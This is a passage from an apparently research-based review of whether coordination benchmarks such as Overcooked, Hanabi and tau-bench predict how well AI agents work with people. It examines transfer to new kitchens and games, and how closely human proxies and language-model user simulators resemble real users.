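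Testing with real people doesn't fully solve this. In early trials, people's play varied so much that Knott and colleagues could learn little without a huge sample, and rare situations may not come up at all. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a situation that makes the agent freeze. A study of 240 games, the size of Chaudhary and colleagues', would have about a 21% chance of including at least one such game. A service with 100,000 games a day would have about 100. Two agents with the same score can therefore differ a lot in how often they fail people in real use.

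### A kitchen with secrets

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen and nothing happens by chance, so a pair could in principle memorise a sequence of moves. Neither cook knows anything that the other needs to find out. In Gessler and colleagues' new version, OvercookedV2, cooks see only the squares near them. There are several ingredients, the game picks a recipe at random, and a sign shows the recipe only to a cook who is close enough. Starting positions can also be random.

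The new layouts pose three kinds of problem. In some, the cook who sees the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the partner but deducts points. Self-play agents avoid losing points by inventing a private code that strangers don't understand, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Other layouts have no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. Strangers then have to try out signals and settle on a code during the game, which they can't do with a fixed strategy. In the "demo" layouts, one cook starts on the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients going into the pot.

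In the new game, experience with varied positions is not always enough for agents to coordinate. On one layout where cooks must settle on a code, self-play agents scored 194 with copies of themselves but −30 in cross-play, when paired with one another (wrong deliveries lose points). Varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −12, and other-play raised it to −11. Fictitious Co-Play did best with 23, but scored only 95 with copies of itself. The researchers suspect that more training partners would have helped. Unfamiliar positions still matter in this game, since varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 on the simpler demo layout.

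A good score with strangers on these layouts would be better evidence of coordination than one on the originals, but only of coordination without speech. Some researchers have started to use the new version. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) includes the simpler demo layout among its tests. Others still use the old version, including Kang and colleagues, who tested their method on all five original layouts in 2026.

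### Soup without teamwork

In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve soup alone, so researchers say the layout has required cooperation. Counter Circuit doesn't require cooperation, because one cook can do everything. A team could get the same score there whether the cooks pass onions across the counter, work separately, or leave all the work to the human.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measured cooperation separately from the score. They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and by the facts it makes true. Player $i$'s action depends on an earlier action by player $j$ if

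$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i),$$

where $\text{add}(a_j)$ is the set of facts that $j$'s action makes true and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is the set of preconditions of $i$'s action. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action supplies what the second needs. The pair of actions counts as a constructive interdependence if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves and doesn't just go back and forth between the cooks.

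The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four agents. One was a Fictitious Co-Play agent, and the other three (COLE, MEP and HSP) came from later methods that also train an agent with a varied set of partners. The researchers also counted the human players' overtures, which are actions that could have supplied something the agent needed, and the share that the agent didn't take up.

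| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive interdependences | Overtures ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive interdependences | Overtures ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

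In Counter Circuit, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was only 0.19. MEP ranked second there on score but last on interdependence. In Forced Coordination, the correlation was 0.81. Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reliable proxy for cooperation when the task requires players to cooperate.

This second result is less informative than it sounds, because in Forced Coordination the score and the number of interdependences measure practically the same thing. Every soup requires three onions and a dish to be handed across the counter, so four handovers in all. A soup is worth 20 points, so COLE's 56.9 points are about 2.8 soups, and its 11.4 interdependences come to 4.0 per soup. The other three agents come to 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0. Players can't score in this layout without handing things over, but an agent could do that by putting onions on the counter at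 a steady pace, without adapting to anyone.

The percentages of ignored overtures could be too high, especially in Counter Circuit, where the person has other uses for the counter. Someone who puts an onion on the counter may be offering it, or may just want a free hand to pick up a dish. A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem. In Counter Circuit, the script kept placing onions on the middle counter for the agent to cook. COLE and MEP delivered about two soups per game but ignored 89% and 76% of the overtures, respectively. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored all of them and delivered nothing.

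Those two zeros support the score, because it exposed the agents' weakness when their partner kept passing onions. Human partners hide that weakness by going to the pot themselves. It is also possible that HSP and Fictitious Co-Play had never encountered a counter covered in onions, and got stuck in the way Gessler and colleagues describe.

Biswas and colleagues then retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence on top of the points for soup. The agents learned to produce more of this interdependence, but their scores stayed about the same, so the scores alone wouldn't have revealed the change. The experiment didn't test whether people preferred the retrained agents.

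### Why a user might not care

A person who wants soup may not mind how the team made it, so more handovers may be no better unless they produce more soup. Many useful machines work without handing anything to anyone, and a cook may be glad of a partner that looks after one pot and leaves the other alone.

In the preprint of their paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) reply that an agent meant to work with strangers should suit any partner, including one who wants to cooperate. If a person passes an onion and the agent ignores it, the person has wasted effort and may stop trusting the agent. This is a good reason to want an agent that can respond when a person tries to cooperate, but not to want as many handovers as possible, since an agent that keeps passing onions to someone who would rather work alone is also a bad partner.

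The measure also leaves out some coordination. Two cooks who keep out of each other's way in Coordination Ring are coordinating in the ordinary sense, because each one's best move depends on the other's, but no object changes hands. A low count therefore doesn't prove that a team coordinated badly.

Still, the reply on the user's behalf only works if the agent contributes something. The preprint describes a team in which the human does everything and the agent stays out of the way. That team could score the same as one whose agent cooks half the soup, but any user would care which one they had. Having each person also play a round alone would be a simple way to tell the two apart. If someone delivers four soups alone and four with the agent, the agent has added nothing.

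A score earned by working separately is some evidence about jobs that people and agents can split in the same way, but poor evidence about jobs the agent can't finish alone, like the warehouse one.

### What people think of their partners

Users can stop using an agent they dislike, so their experience of it matters in deployment even if it doesn't affect the score. Experience and score can differ widely. Hu and colleagues had shown that other-play scored far better with people than self-play did, which gave some reason to expect that people would like it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules.

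The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more and felt they understood it better. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

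The dislike came mainly from people who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues point out that experts are likely to be the first users of AI in many workplaces. If so, a study with random online volunteers could miss the objections that matter most.

The 2021 study compared only two agents, and its result doesn't hold for learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some of the best-liked agents had learned by off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions by training agents to rely on what the game itself reveals. These agents also had some of the highest scores when playing with copies of themselves.

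Across the whole experiment, the correlation between the score people achieved with an agent and their rating of its teamwork was 0.35, or 0.20 when a bot that moved at random was excluded. With that bot excluded, the correlation between an agent's average score with unrelated programs and its ratings was only 0.05. These correlations would be fairly weak even if good agents were generally popular, because each person rated only two agents and people use rating scales differently. But they do show that a score is a poor guide to whether a particular person will like an agent.

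Visible blunders seem to explain part of the difference. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable. Such a blunder can lower the team's score only slightly and still convince a person that the partner isn't paying attention.

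Researchers are also developing questionnaires to measure these impressions more consistently. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on three studies with 409 people, including 94 who played Hanabi with another person and with two programs.

In some experiments, people prefer the agent that scores higher. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, first had 59 people compare two Overcooked agents that they could not control. On four of the five layouts, people preferred the agent with the higher score.

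In a second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent. They could tell the first whether to favour or avoid delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. The second showed its settings but didn't let people change them, and the third hid them. After adjusting for score, people rated the controllable version as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two. Being able to control the settings, rather than having them hidden, raised these ratings slightly more than one extra soup per round did. When people could choose a partner for the final round, they were most likely to pick the controllable version.

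Participants didn't always use the controls to get the most soup. On three layouts, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think people wanted a partner whose next move they could predict. Some may not have known which settings were best, since they had only three rounds with the controllable agent on each layout before choosing. But even if McDonald and Gonzalez are wrong about the reason, people still preferred to have control. A standard Overcooked test would not have revealed this preference, because nobody can give the agent instructions.

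## Whether skill carries over to a new kitchen or game

The second premise is that skill at coordinating in a game carries over to other tasks. The easiest test for an agent is to rearrange the kitchen while keeping the recipe, moves and scoring the same. An agent that can't coordinate well in the new layout is unlikely to do so in a warehouse without more training.

Most Overcooked agents are never tested in a new kitchen, because their developers train and test a separate agent for each layout. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents on single layouts by Fictitious Co-Play and by E3T, a newer method whose training partner acts partly at random. They then tested the agents in 100 program-generated kitchens, and neither kind scored a point in any of them. People who played with agents trained in a different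 kitchen also rated them the most frustrating partners in the study.

Jha and colleagues think that such agents learn to go to the third square from the left and press "interact", and never learn the general idea of cooking onions and delivering soup. If so, the zero scores are weak evidence about coordination, because an agent that can't find the pot scores zero even if it can partly anticipate its partner's next move.

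A developer could also reply that nobody would move an agent to a new kitchen without retraining it. Then only the training method has to carry over. This weaker claim has some support within Overcooked. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play worked better with people than self-play agents did across the five original layouts, though Chaudhary and colleagues' newer method had a clear lead on only one of two. But retraining requires a simulation of the new workplace and the people in it, which is easy to build for an Overcooked kitchen but hard to build for a hospital.

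### Training in many kitchens

The obvious remedy is to train one agent in many different kitchens. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this. A generator creates training kitchens by adding objects to an empty grid one at a time: up to 15 walls, the two cooks, and one or two each of serving spots, onion piles, pots and bowl piles. The agents are then tested in the five original layouts and 32 others, none of which they see in training. Many of the 32 are mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of one another.

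The researchers compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens. Domain randomisation, which roboticists also use, draws them at random. PLR replays the kitchens from which the agent still has most to learn, and ACCEL makes small edits to earlier ones. In PAIRED, a second program learns to design kitchens while the cooks learn to use them. These are the average scores of agents playing with copies of themselves, for the network design that did best:

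| Training kitchens | Five original layouts | 32 other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Replayed (PLR) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Edited (ACCEL) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Designed (PAIRED) | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

Each soup is worth 20 points, and even the PAIRED agents averaged less than one soup per game on the original layouts. They delivered two or more in 14.6% of games. Part of the problem was that about a quarter of the random training kitchens were impossible to cook in. But the agents' scores also varied widely between kitchens that differed only by a reflection or rotation, where the same plan would have worked.

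Ruhdorfer and colleagues also paired the PAIRED agents with unfamiliar partners from two groups of 24 programs. The agents often did only slightly better than a partner that moved at random. This is a weak test of cooperation, because the agents could barely make soup with copies of themselves.

Jha and colleagues had much more success with a narrower generator. It keeps only the walls of one of the five original layouts and puts the pots, onions, plates and serving spots in new places, with at least one of each within reach. Sometimes it rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five originals. Their agents trained for 3 billion timesteps, so even with a new kitchen at every step they would have seen fewer than one in 38 million of them. Each agent played only with itself. The researchers call the method Cross-Environment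 Cooperation.

On the five original layouts, these agents averaged about 131 points in cross-play, more than the agents trained on those layouts, including the ones that had practised with varied partners. This is surprising because self-play normally produces private conventions. A plausible explanation is that a habit like always going clockwise works in one kitchen but fails in the next, while getting out of a partner's way is useful nearly everywhere.

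Varied tasks don't remove private conventions entirely, though. Jha and colleagues also used a tiny game in which two agents earn points by standing on opposite green squares. With the squares in new places every game, agents trained this way scored 0.93 with strangers on a scale where perfect play earns about 0.96. The researchers then added a pair of pink squares that would do just as well, and the score fell to 0.40. They describe the reduction as slight, but it is more than half. (Fictitious Co-Play did worse still, with 0.25.)

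### People in an unfamiliar kitchen

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific. Forty played in the Counter Circuit kitchen and forty in Coordination Ring, with a different type of agent in each 200-timestep game. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they scored significantly more with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there (p < 0.001). They scored less than E3T agents, which had also trained there.

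People nevertheless liked the agents new to the kitchen best, rating them the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. They also bumped into them less often than into any other agent. The researchers tested another version with some extra training in that kitchen, and its ratings were significantly higher than E3T's (p < 0.01). The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to people will score less when the people play badly. That may be right, but the agents could equally have scored lower because they hadn't trained in that kitchen.

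This is the best evidence for the second premise so far, because people noticed and valued something the agents had learned elsewhere. But the test kitchens were similar to the training kitchens. Both used wall layouts from the five seen in training, and nobody tested the agents with people in a kitchen with new walls.

In a later version of their paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested kitchens with different walls, though without human players. They retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and ran them on the 32 other layouts, where they averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and a score so close to zero may partly reflect a mismatch between the two versions of the software. If the result holds up, the agents' skill carries over to kitchens where the pots have moved, but not to kitchens with different walls.

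### Varying the partners too

Jha and colleagues found that varying both kitchens and partners in training worked worse than varying kitchens alone. When they gave their agents a training partner that acted at random about half the time, the average cross-play score on the original layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the noise made learning harder and that larger networks and longer training would be needed.

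A year later, Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work by applying Fictitious Co-Play's method in Jha and colleagues' generated kitchens. They trained the new agent with six self-play agents, using an early, a middle and a late version of each.

The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Doing this well requires anticipating both its partner's move and how the soup will change. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

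Their results conflict with the idea that training in varied kitchens can replace training with varied partners. In a foraging game where both players must stand on the same one of two goals, agents trained only on varied tasks coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the goal positions and the partner were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied tasks and varied partners. Conventions also persisted in Overcooked. In the same corner of Coordination Ring, holding the same onion, some self-play partners set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

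The kind of variety among partners seems to matter more than the amount, which would help reconcile the two findings. A partner that acts at random is mostly unreliable, and an agent can't learn much from it about people's habits. Zhang and colleagues' partners were competent cooks with different habits, plus some beginners. Within a given kitchen, they differed from one another about as much as Fictitious Co-Play's partners do.

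The 73 participants each played on Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with six types of agent. The new agent scored significantly more than the other five, which were Cross-Environment Cooperation and four kinds of specialist trained in the test kitchen. People also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. This agrees with Jha and colleagues' main result, that an agent can be a better partner in a kitchen it has never seen than a specialist is in the kitchen it trained in.

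There are two reasons for caution about the size of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agent with E3T, the only specialist that had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when playing with people. Their agent also took far more computation than its predecessor. Both trained for 3 billion timesteps, but training the new agent's six partners took another 18 billion.

Zhang and colleagues say that nobody had successfully combined variety in kitchens with variety in training partners before. That seems too strong, because *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) had already selected kitchens and partners in pairs and reported better results with people than rival methods. Researchers are also starting to measure transfer to new teammates separately from transfer to new layouts. For example, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement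 Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) holds back some teammates and some layouts for testing.

What the new agent learned looks a little like a general skill. Researchers could tell from its internal state, better than chance, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and their accuracy improved as a game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent used the nearest pot if its partner was good. Otherwise, it filled the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked. Judging what a colleague can be trusted with would also be useful in a warehouse. But all the kitchens had the same recipe, moves and scoring rule, which would all be different in a warehouse.

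### Language models as cooks

The agents above learned to cook from scratch by trial and error. A language model's training already covers what onions and pots are for, so it might do better in an unfamiliar kitchen. *DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested five image-reading models in 20 kitchens based on the commercial game, some with moving floors or counters. The model receives an overhead image of the kitchen with a grid drawn over it, and outputs an action and a square. The software handles the walking, and the game pauses while the model generates its answer. Each game has four orders.

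GPT-6 Astra completed 35.0% of the orders and Muse Spark 1.3 completed 28.8%. The other three models completed between 7.5% and 12.5%. A simple hand-written program, given the location of everything, completed 21.3%. No model completed all four orders in any game, though each model played each kitchen only once per condition and with little reasoning time. GPT-6 Astra delivered at least one correct dish in 18 of the 20 kitchens, so its ability is not tied to one floor plan.

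It is hard to say how much of this is coordination. Even GPT-6 Astra named a wrong square or an impossible action in about 15% of its commands, and the weakest model did so in about half. On the three maps where the cooks can't reach each other's side and must pass items across, GPT-6 Astra completed 58% of orders, well above its average. But it was directing the cooks on both sides, so this doesn't show teamwork between two parties.

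The same model controlled both cooks, though, which makes DuoCook a form of self-play, where private conventions do no harm. In the main test, the model also received a text description of what the other cook was doing and which square it was heading for, which a stranger would not announce. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a model can work out the intentions of an independent partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) comes closer to testing this, since it pairs language models that have agreed on nothing in advance and must coordinate through conversation.

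### From one game to another

Agents like Jha and colleagues' can't move to a different game at all. Their Overcooked network has six outputs, one for each action, and none of them gives a hint in Hanabi. A language model can play anything that someone can describe to it in words, which makes a comparison between games possible. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, ran four models through Overcooked, Hanabi and two chasing games, in which a pair has to escape from an opponent or catch one. The models are old, but the comparison is still unusual. In these tests, each model played with a copy of itself:

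| Model | Overcooked (average of five layouts) | Hanabi (out of 25) | Escaping | Catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 183 | 13.3 | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 8.3 | 67% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 101 | 0.3 | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48 | 1.3 | 33% | 67% |

The four models rank in almost the same order in every game. Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo swap places in Hanabi, but only one point separates them there, over a handful of games. The Overcooked scores would have closely predicted the Hanabi ranking ($\rho = 0.8$). But the models differ so much in general ability that an arithmetic test might have predicted it too.

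GPT-4-turbo's advantage over specially trained agents in Overcooked did not carry over to Hanabi. It beat the self-play agents on three of the five Overcooked layouts, but in Hanabi it scored 13.3 while the trained agents scored about 24. Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference to Hanabi requiring a player to consider what its partner knows and means, whereas Overcooked mostly requires it to look at the kitchen. GPT-4-turbo reached 13.3 only when the researchers made it interpret its partner's move and then check its own before playing. Without those steps, it scored 4.3.

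GPT-4-turbo coped with unfamiliar partners in both games. In Overcooked, it mostly did as well with human proxies as agents designed to work with unfamiliar partners did. In Hanabi, it averaged 15.0 and 12.0 with two unfamiliar programs, and 13.7 with itself. An agent trained by self-play averaged 23.7 with itself, but 11.3 and 8.0 with the same two programs. The samples are tiny (three games per pairing in Hanabi), but the result makes sense because a model that never trained with a partner can't have developed private conventions with one.

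A stricter test is to train a model in one coordination game and see whether it improves in another. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, trained a small language model on Hanabi positions in which a stronger model had rated the possible moves. The small model's Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points. They then tested it in a game where ten players each name a number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Over two runs of 200 games, the share of wins rose from 61.0% to 73.0% in one run and from 60.5% to 71.5% in the other.

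That improvement is probably not luck, but training on Hanabi may have made the model better at keeping track of information rather than at cooperating. The model also improved, by up to 6.4 percentage points, at answering questions about the order of events in long texts. Training a second copy of the model on a solo puzzle of similar difficulty would have helped to separate the two explanations. In addition, all ten players were copies of the same model.

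No published study appears to have had people play two different coordination games with the same set of agents and compared how the agents ranked in each. No study seems to have tested agents from Overcooked or Hanabi in a physical task either. Anyone who uses an Overcooked ranking to choose an AI partner for warehouse workers is therefore assuming that the ranking carries over to physical work, when no one seems to have tested with people whether rankings carry over even from one game to another.

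## Whether simulated partners stand in for people

Testing an agent with people is slow and expensive, so researchers do much of their testing with simulated partners. In Overcooked and Hanabi, these are usually human proxies, which are models trained on records of human play. For AI assistants, they are usually user simulators, which are language models instructed to play a customer, a patient or some other user. The third premise is that these partners respond as people do. To show which of two agents is better, though, they only have to help and hinder each agent about as much as people would.

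### Imitations of Overcooked players

Carroll and colleagues tested the same kinds of agent with a human proxy and then with 60 people, so their 2019 study is still a good check on proxies. To build the proxy, they first discarded recordings in which a pair had scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. For each layout, they split the remaining recordings in half and trained five models to imitate the players in each half. They then picked one model from each half by hand, using one as a training partner and the other as the proxy. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner because they expected imitations to play worse than the people they copy.

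The imitations were mediocre players. They sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes them act at random after three timesteps in the same spot. On three layouts, most of them scored about as much with copies of themselves as an average human did, but they scored significantly less on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

When paired with the proxy, self-play agents struggled to match even a plain imitation of a person. Results with the proxy correctly predicted that the agent trained with an imitation would be the best partner for people, although its lead was smaller with people. With them, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and an agent from population-based training, which practises with a changing group of other agents (p < .01).

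Carroll and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because people learned the self-play agents' habits and got out of their way. The proxy doesn't learn during a game, so it would keep blocking the agent.

The proxy also favoured the winning agent, whose training partner was the same type of model as the proxy and had learned from the same pool of players. The agent had therefore practised with something much closer to the proxy than to a real person.

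Even so, the two imitations differed enough to make one kind of agent fail. On two layouts, the researchers tested a planning program that chose its moves by assuming its partner would behave exactly like the training imitation. It got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy, while a planner that had an exact model of the proxy did well. An agent can evidently depend on details of one simulated partner that even a very similar partner doesn't share.

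The proxy predicted the direction of an effect correctly but exaggerated its size, so it had relative validity in the looser sense. However, the test with people covered only three kinds of agent, and the best performer had trained very differently from the other two. Even if the proxy distinguished these agents, it may fail to rank two modern agents that both trained with varied partners.

### Imitations of Hanabi players

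Dizdarević and colleagues had far more recordings when they built human proxies for their 2025 Hanabi challenge. They used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all by players who follow a shared collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They first trained models to imitate these players by predicting a player's next move from everything that player had seen so far. Such models are brittle because one odd move can lead to a situation that never occurred in the recordings. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the models lost all their lives and scored zero about 71% of the time.

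Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the imitations through self-play, while trying to keep them from drifting away from human habits. Training minimised

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{play}} + \lambda\,D,$$

where $L_{\text{play}}$ falls as the proxy gets better at the game, and $D$ measures how far its move probabilities are from those of the original imitation. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training penalises unfamiliar moves. Afterwards, only about 0.3% of the three-player games ended with zero points.

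The researchers tested whether the proxies still played like people after self-play. On games held back from training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human's move 63% of the time, which was 3 percentage points lower than before self-play for one proxy and 8 points lower for the other. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% in the recordings. They coordinated very well with the original imitations in most games but failed completely in others.

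This is good evidence that the proxies play like hanab.live's players when their partner also plays like those players. But an agent may give a hint that fits no human convention, and recordings of people who share their conventions contain few examples of how a person would react. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the proxies can adjust because they consider the whole game so far, including their partner's surprising moves. The proxies may still adjust differently from how a person would. Dizdarević and colleagues call play with humans the ultimate validation of the proxies and leave it for future work.

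Most agents on the challenge's leaderboard play 1,000 games with the proxies, which the organisers keep private so that nobody can train with them. In the two-player game, an agent trained by off-belief learning came first with 21.0 points, followed by an agent that had trained with an imitation of people (19.4), Fictitious Co-Play (14.0) and other-play (13.9). Siu and colleagues' experiment with 241 people gives a little independent support for the first place, since off-belief agents were also among the best liked there. The leaderboard has no human scores to check the rest of the order against.

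### Partners of different skill

Agents tested with even a perfect imitation of one group of players could rank differently with another group. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared two Hanabi agents by pairing them with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both agents had learned from about 240,000 games on BoardGameArena. The baseline agent trained with an imitation of the players in those games. The new agent trained with imitations of several skill levels, was penalized for unusual moves, and searched ahead during play.

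The researchers recruited 56 testers, who each played one game with an expert and one with each agent without knowing which was which. These are the average scores with their standard errors:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
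| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |
| All 56 (including two newcomers) | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |

Beginners and intermediate players did better with either agent than with a human expert, while experts did best with another expert. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable to one another because they have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Most of the gaps within a single group could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the change between groups. Relative to the baseline agent, expert partners did about 12 points better with expert testers than with beginners, a difference of roughly 2.7 standard errors if the games are treated as independent.

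The reversal is between people and AI agents, and the two agents were too close to rank in any group. Still, it shows how much a ranking can depend on the partner. The two projects' recordings came from very different players. The BoardGameArena games averaged 15.9 points, while the two-player hanab.live games that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 23.4, and none of those scored below 13. An agent's place on their leaderboard therefore mostly reflects how it plays with strong partners.

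The 2022 study also shows that a simulated partner can overstate how well an agent will do with people. The baseline agent scored 23.2 with the imitation it had trained with and 16.7 with the testers. A simulated partner it had not trained with would have been a fairer test. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the imitation played more steadily than the people it had learned from. It scored 19.7 with a copy of itself, compared with their average of 15.9, partly because it always chose the most likely move and so didn't make their occasional mistakes.

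### Language models as customers

A language model can stand in for a user without any recordings, because a developer can describe the user's situation to it. In tau-bench, a popular benchmark, an AI agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look things up and change a database, but it must follow the company's policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database contains the right changes.

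In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer instead. They collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 different language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those models' trouble following the task instructions, since the models didn't otherwise behave much like people.

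One task was to return an air purifier. The human customer typed a name and postcode, failed the identity check, tried again with a user ID and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o needed three, in complete and courteous sentences. The same differences appear across the whole set of conversations:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
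| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the details at the start, and people were more likely to accuse the agent of being useless. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated version as an "easy mode" for agents. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, which compared 2,124 human conversations about trips, recipes, presents and learning a skill with 1,856 simulated ones. In every scenario but presents, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at once, while people went step by step. The human users talked to a wider range of assistants, though, which may account for some of the difference.

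Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each type of behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o's 49.0% of polite messages against people's 15.3% gives a similarity of about 48. They average such figures into four scores: $D_1$ for style, $D_2$ for how the customer gives information, $D_3$ for clarification and $D_4$ for reactions to errors. The calibration error $E$ is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across five levels of task difficulty. Finally, $R$ is 100 minus the average gap between simulated and human ratings of the agent, as a percentage of the scale. The index is

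$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-E) + R\right].$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulator scored 45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6 for the four kinds of behaviour, 88.1 for calibration and 74.3 for ratings.

The index is a poor guide to success rates, because calibration makes up only a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but scored only 60.3 on the index. GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher, at 62.1, despite a calibration error of 0.339. Apparently, an agent can succeed about as often with a simulator as with customers even when the simulator doesn't sound much like a customer.

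Making a simulator sound more human can make its predictions worse. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. This made it less polite, and so more like people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

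The human customers often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same whether a conversation had passed or failed the check. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, which seems right, though a customer can also fail to notice that the agent returned the wrong item. Replacing the check with a simulated customer's opinion wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1's overall rating of the agent was higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

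All these comparisons with people use a single agent, so they can show whether simulators misstate an agent's success rate, but not whether they rank agents correctly. If simulators overstated every agent's success rate by ten points, developers could still use them to choose the best agent. But a simulated customer who is easy to serve may help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A asks good questions when a customer is vague, agent B doesn't, and B is slightly better at everything else. B could score higher than A with a simulator that provides all the details unprompted, but lower with people.

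### Which customers a simulator resembles

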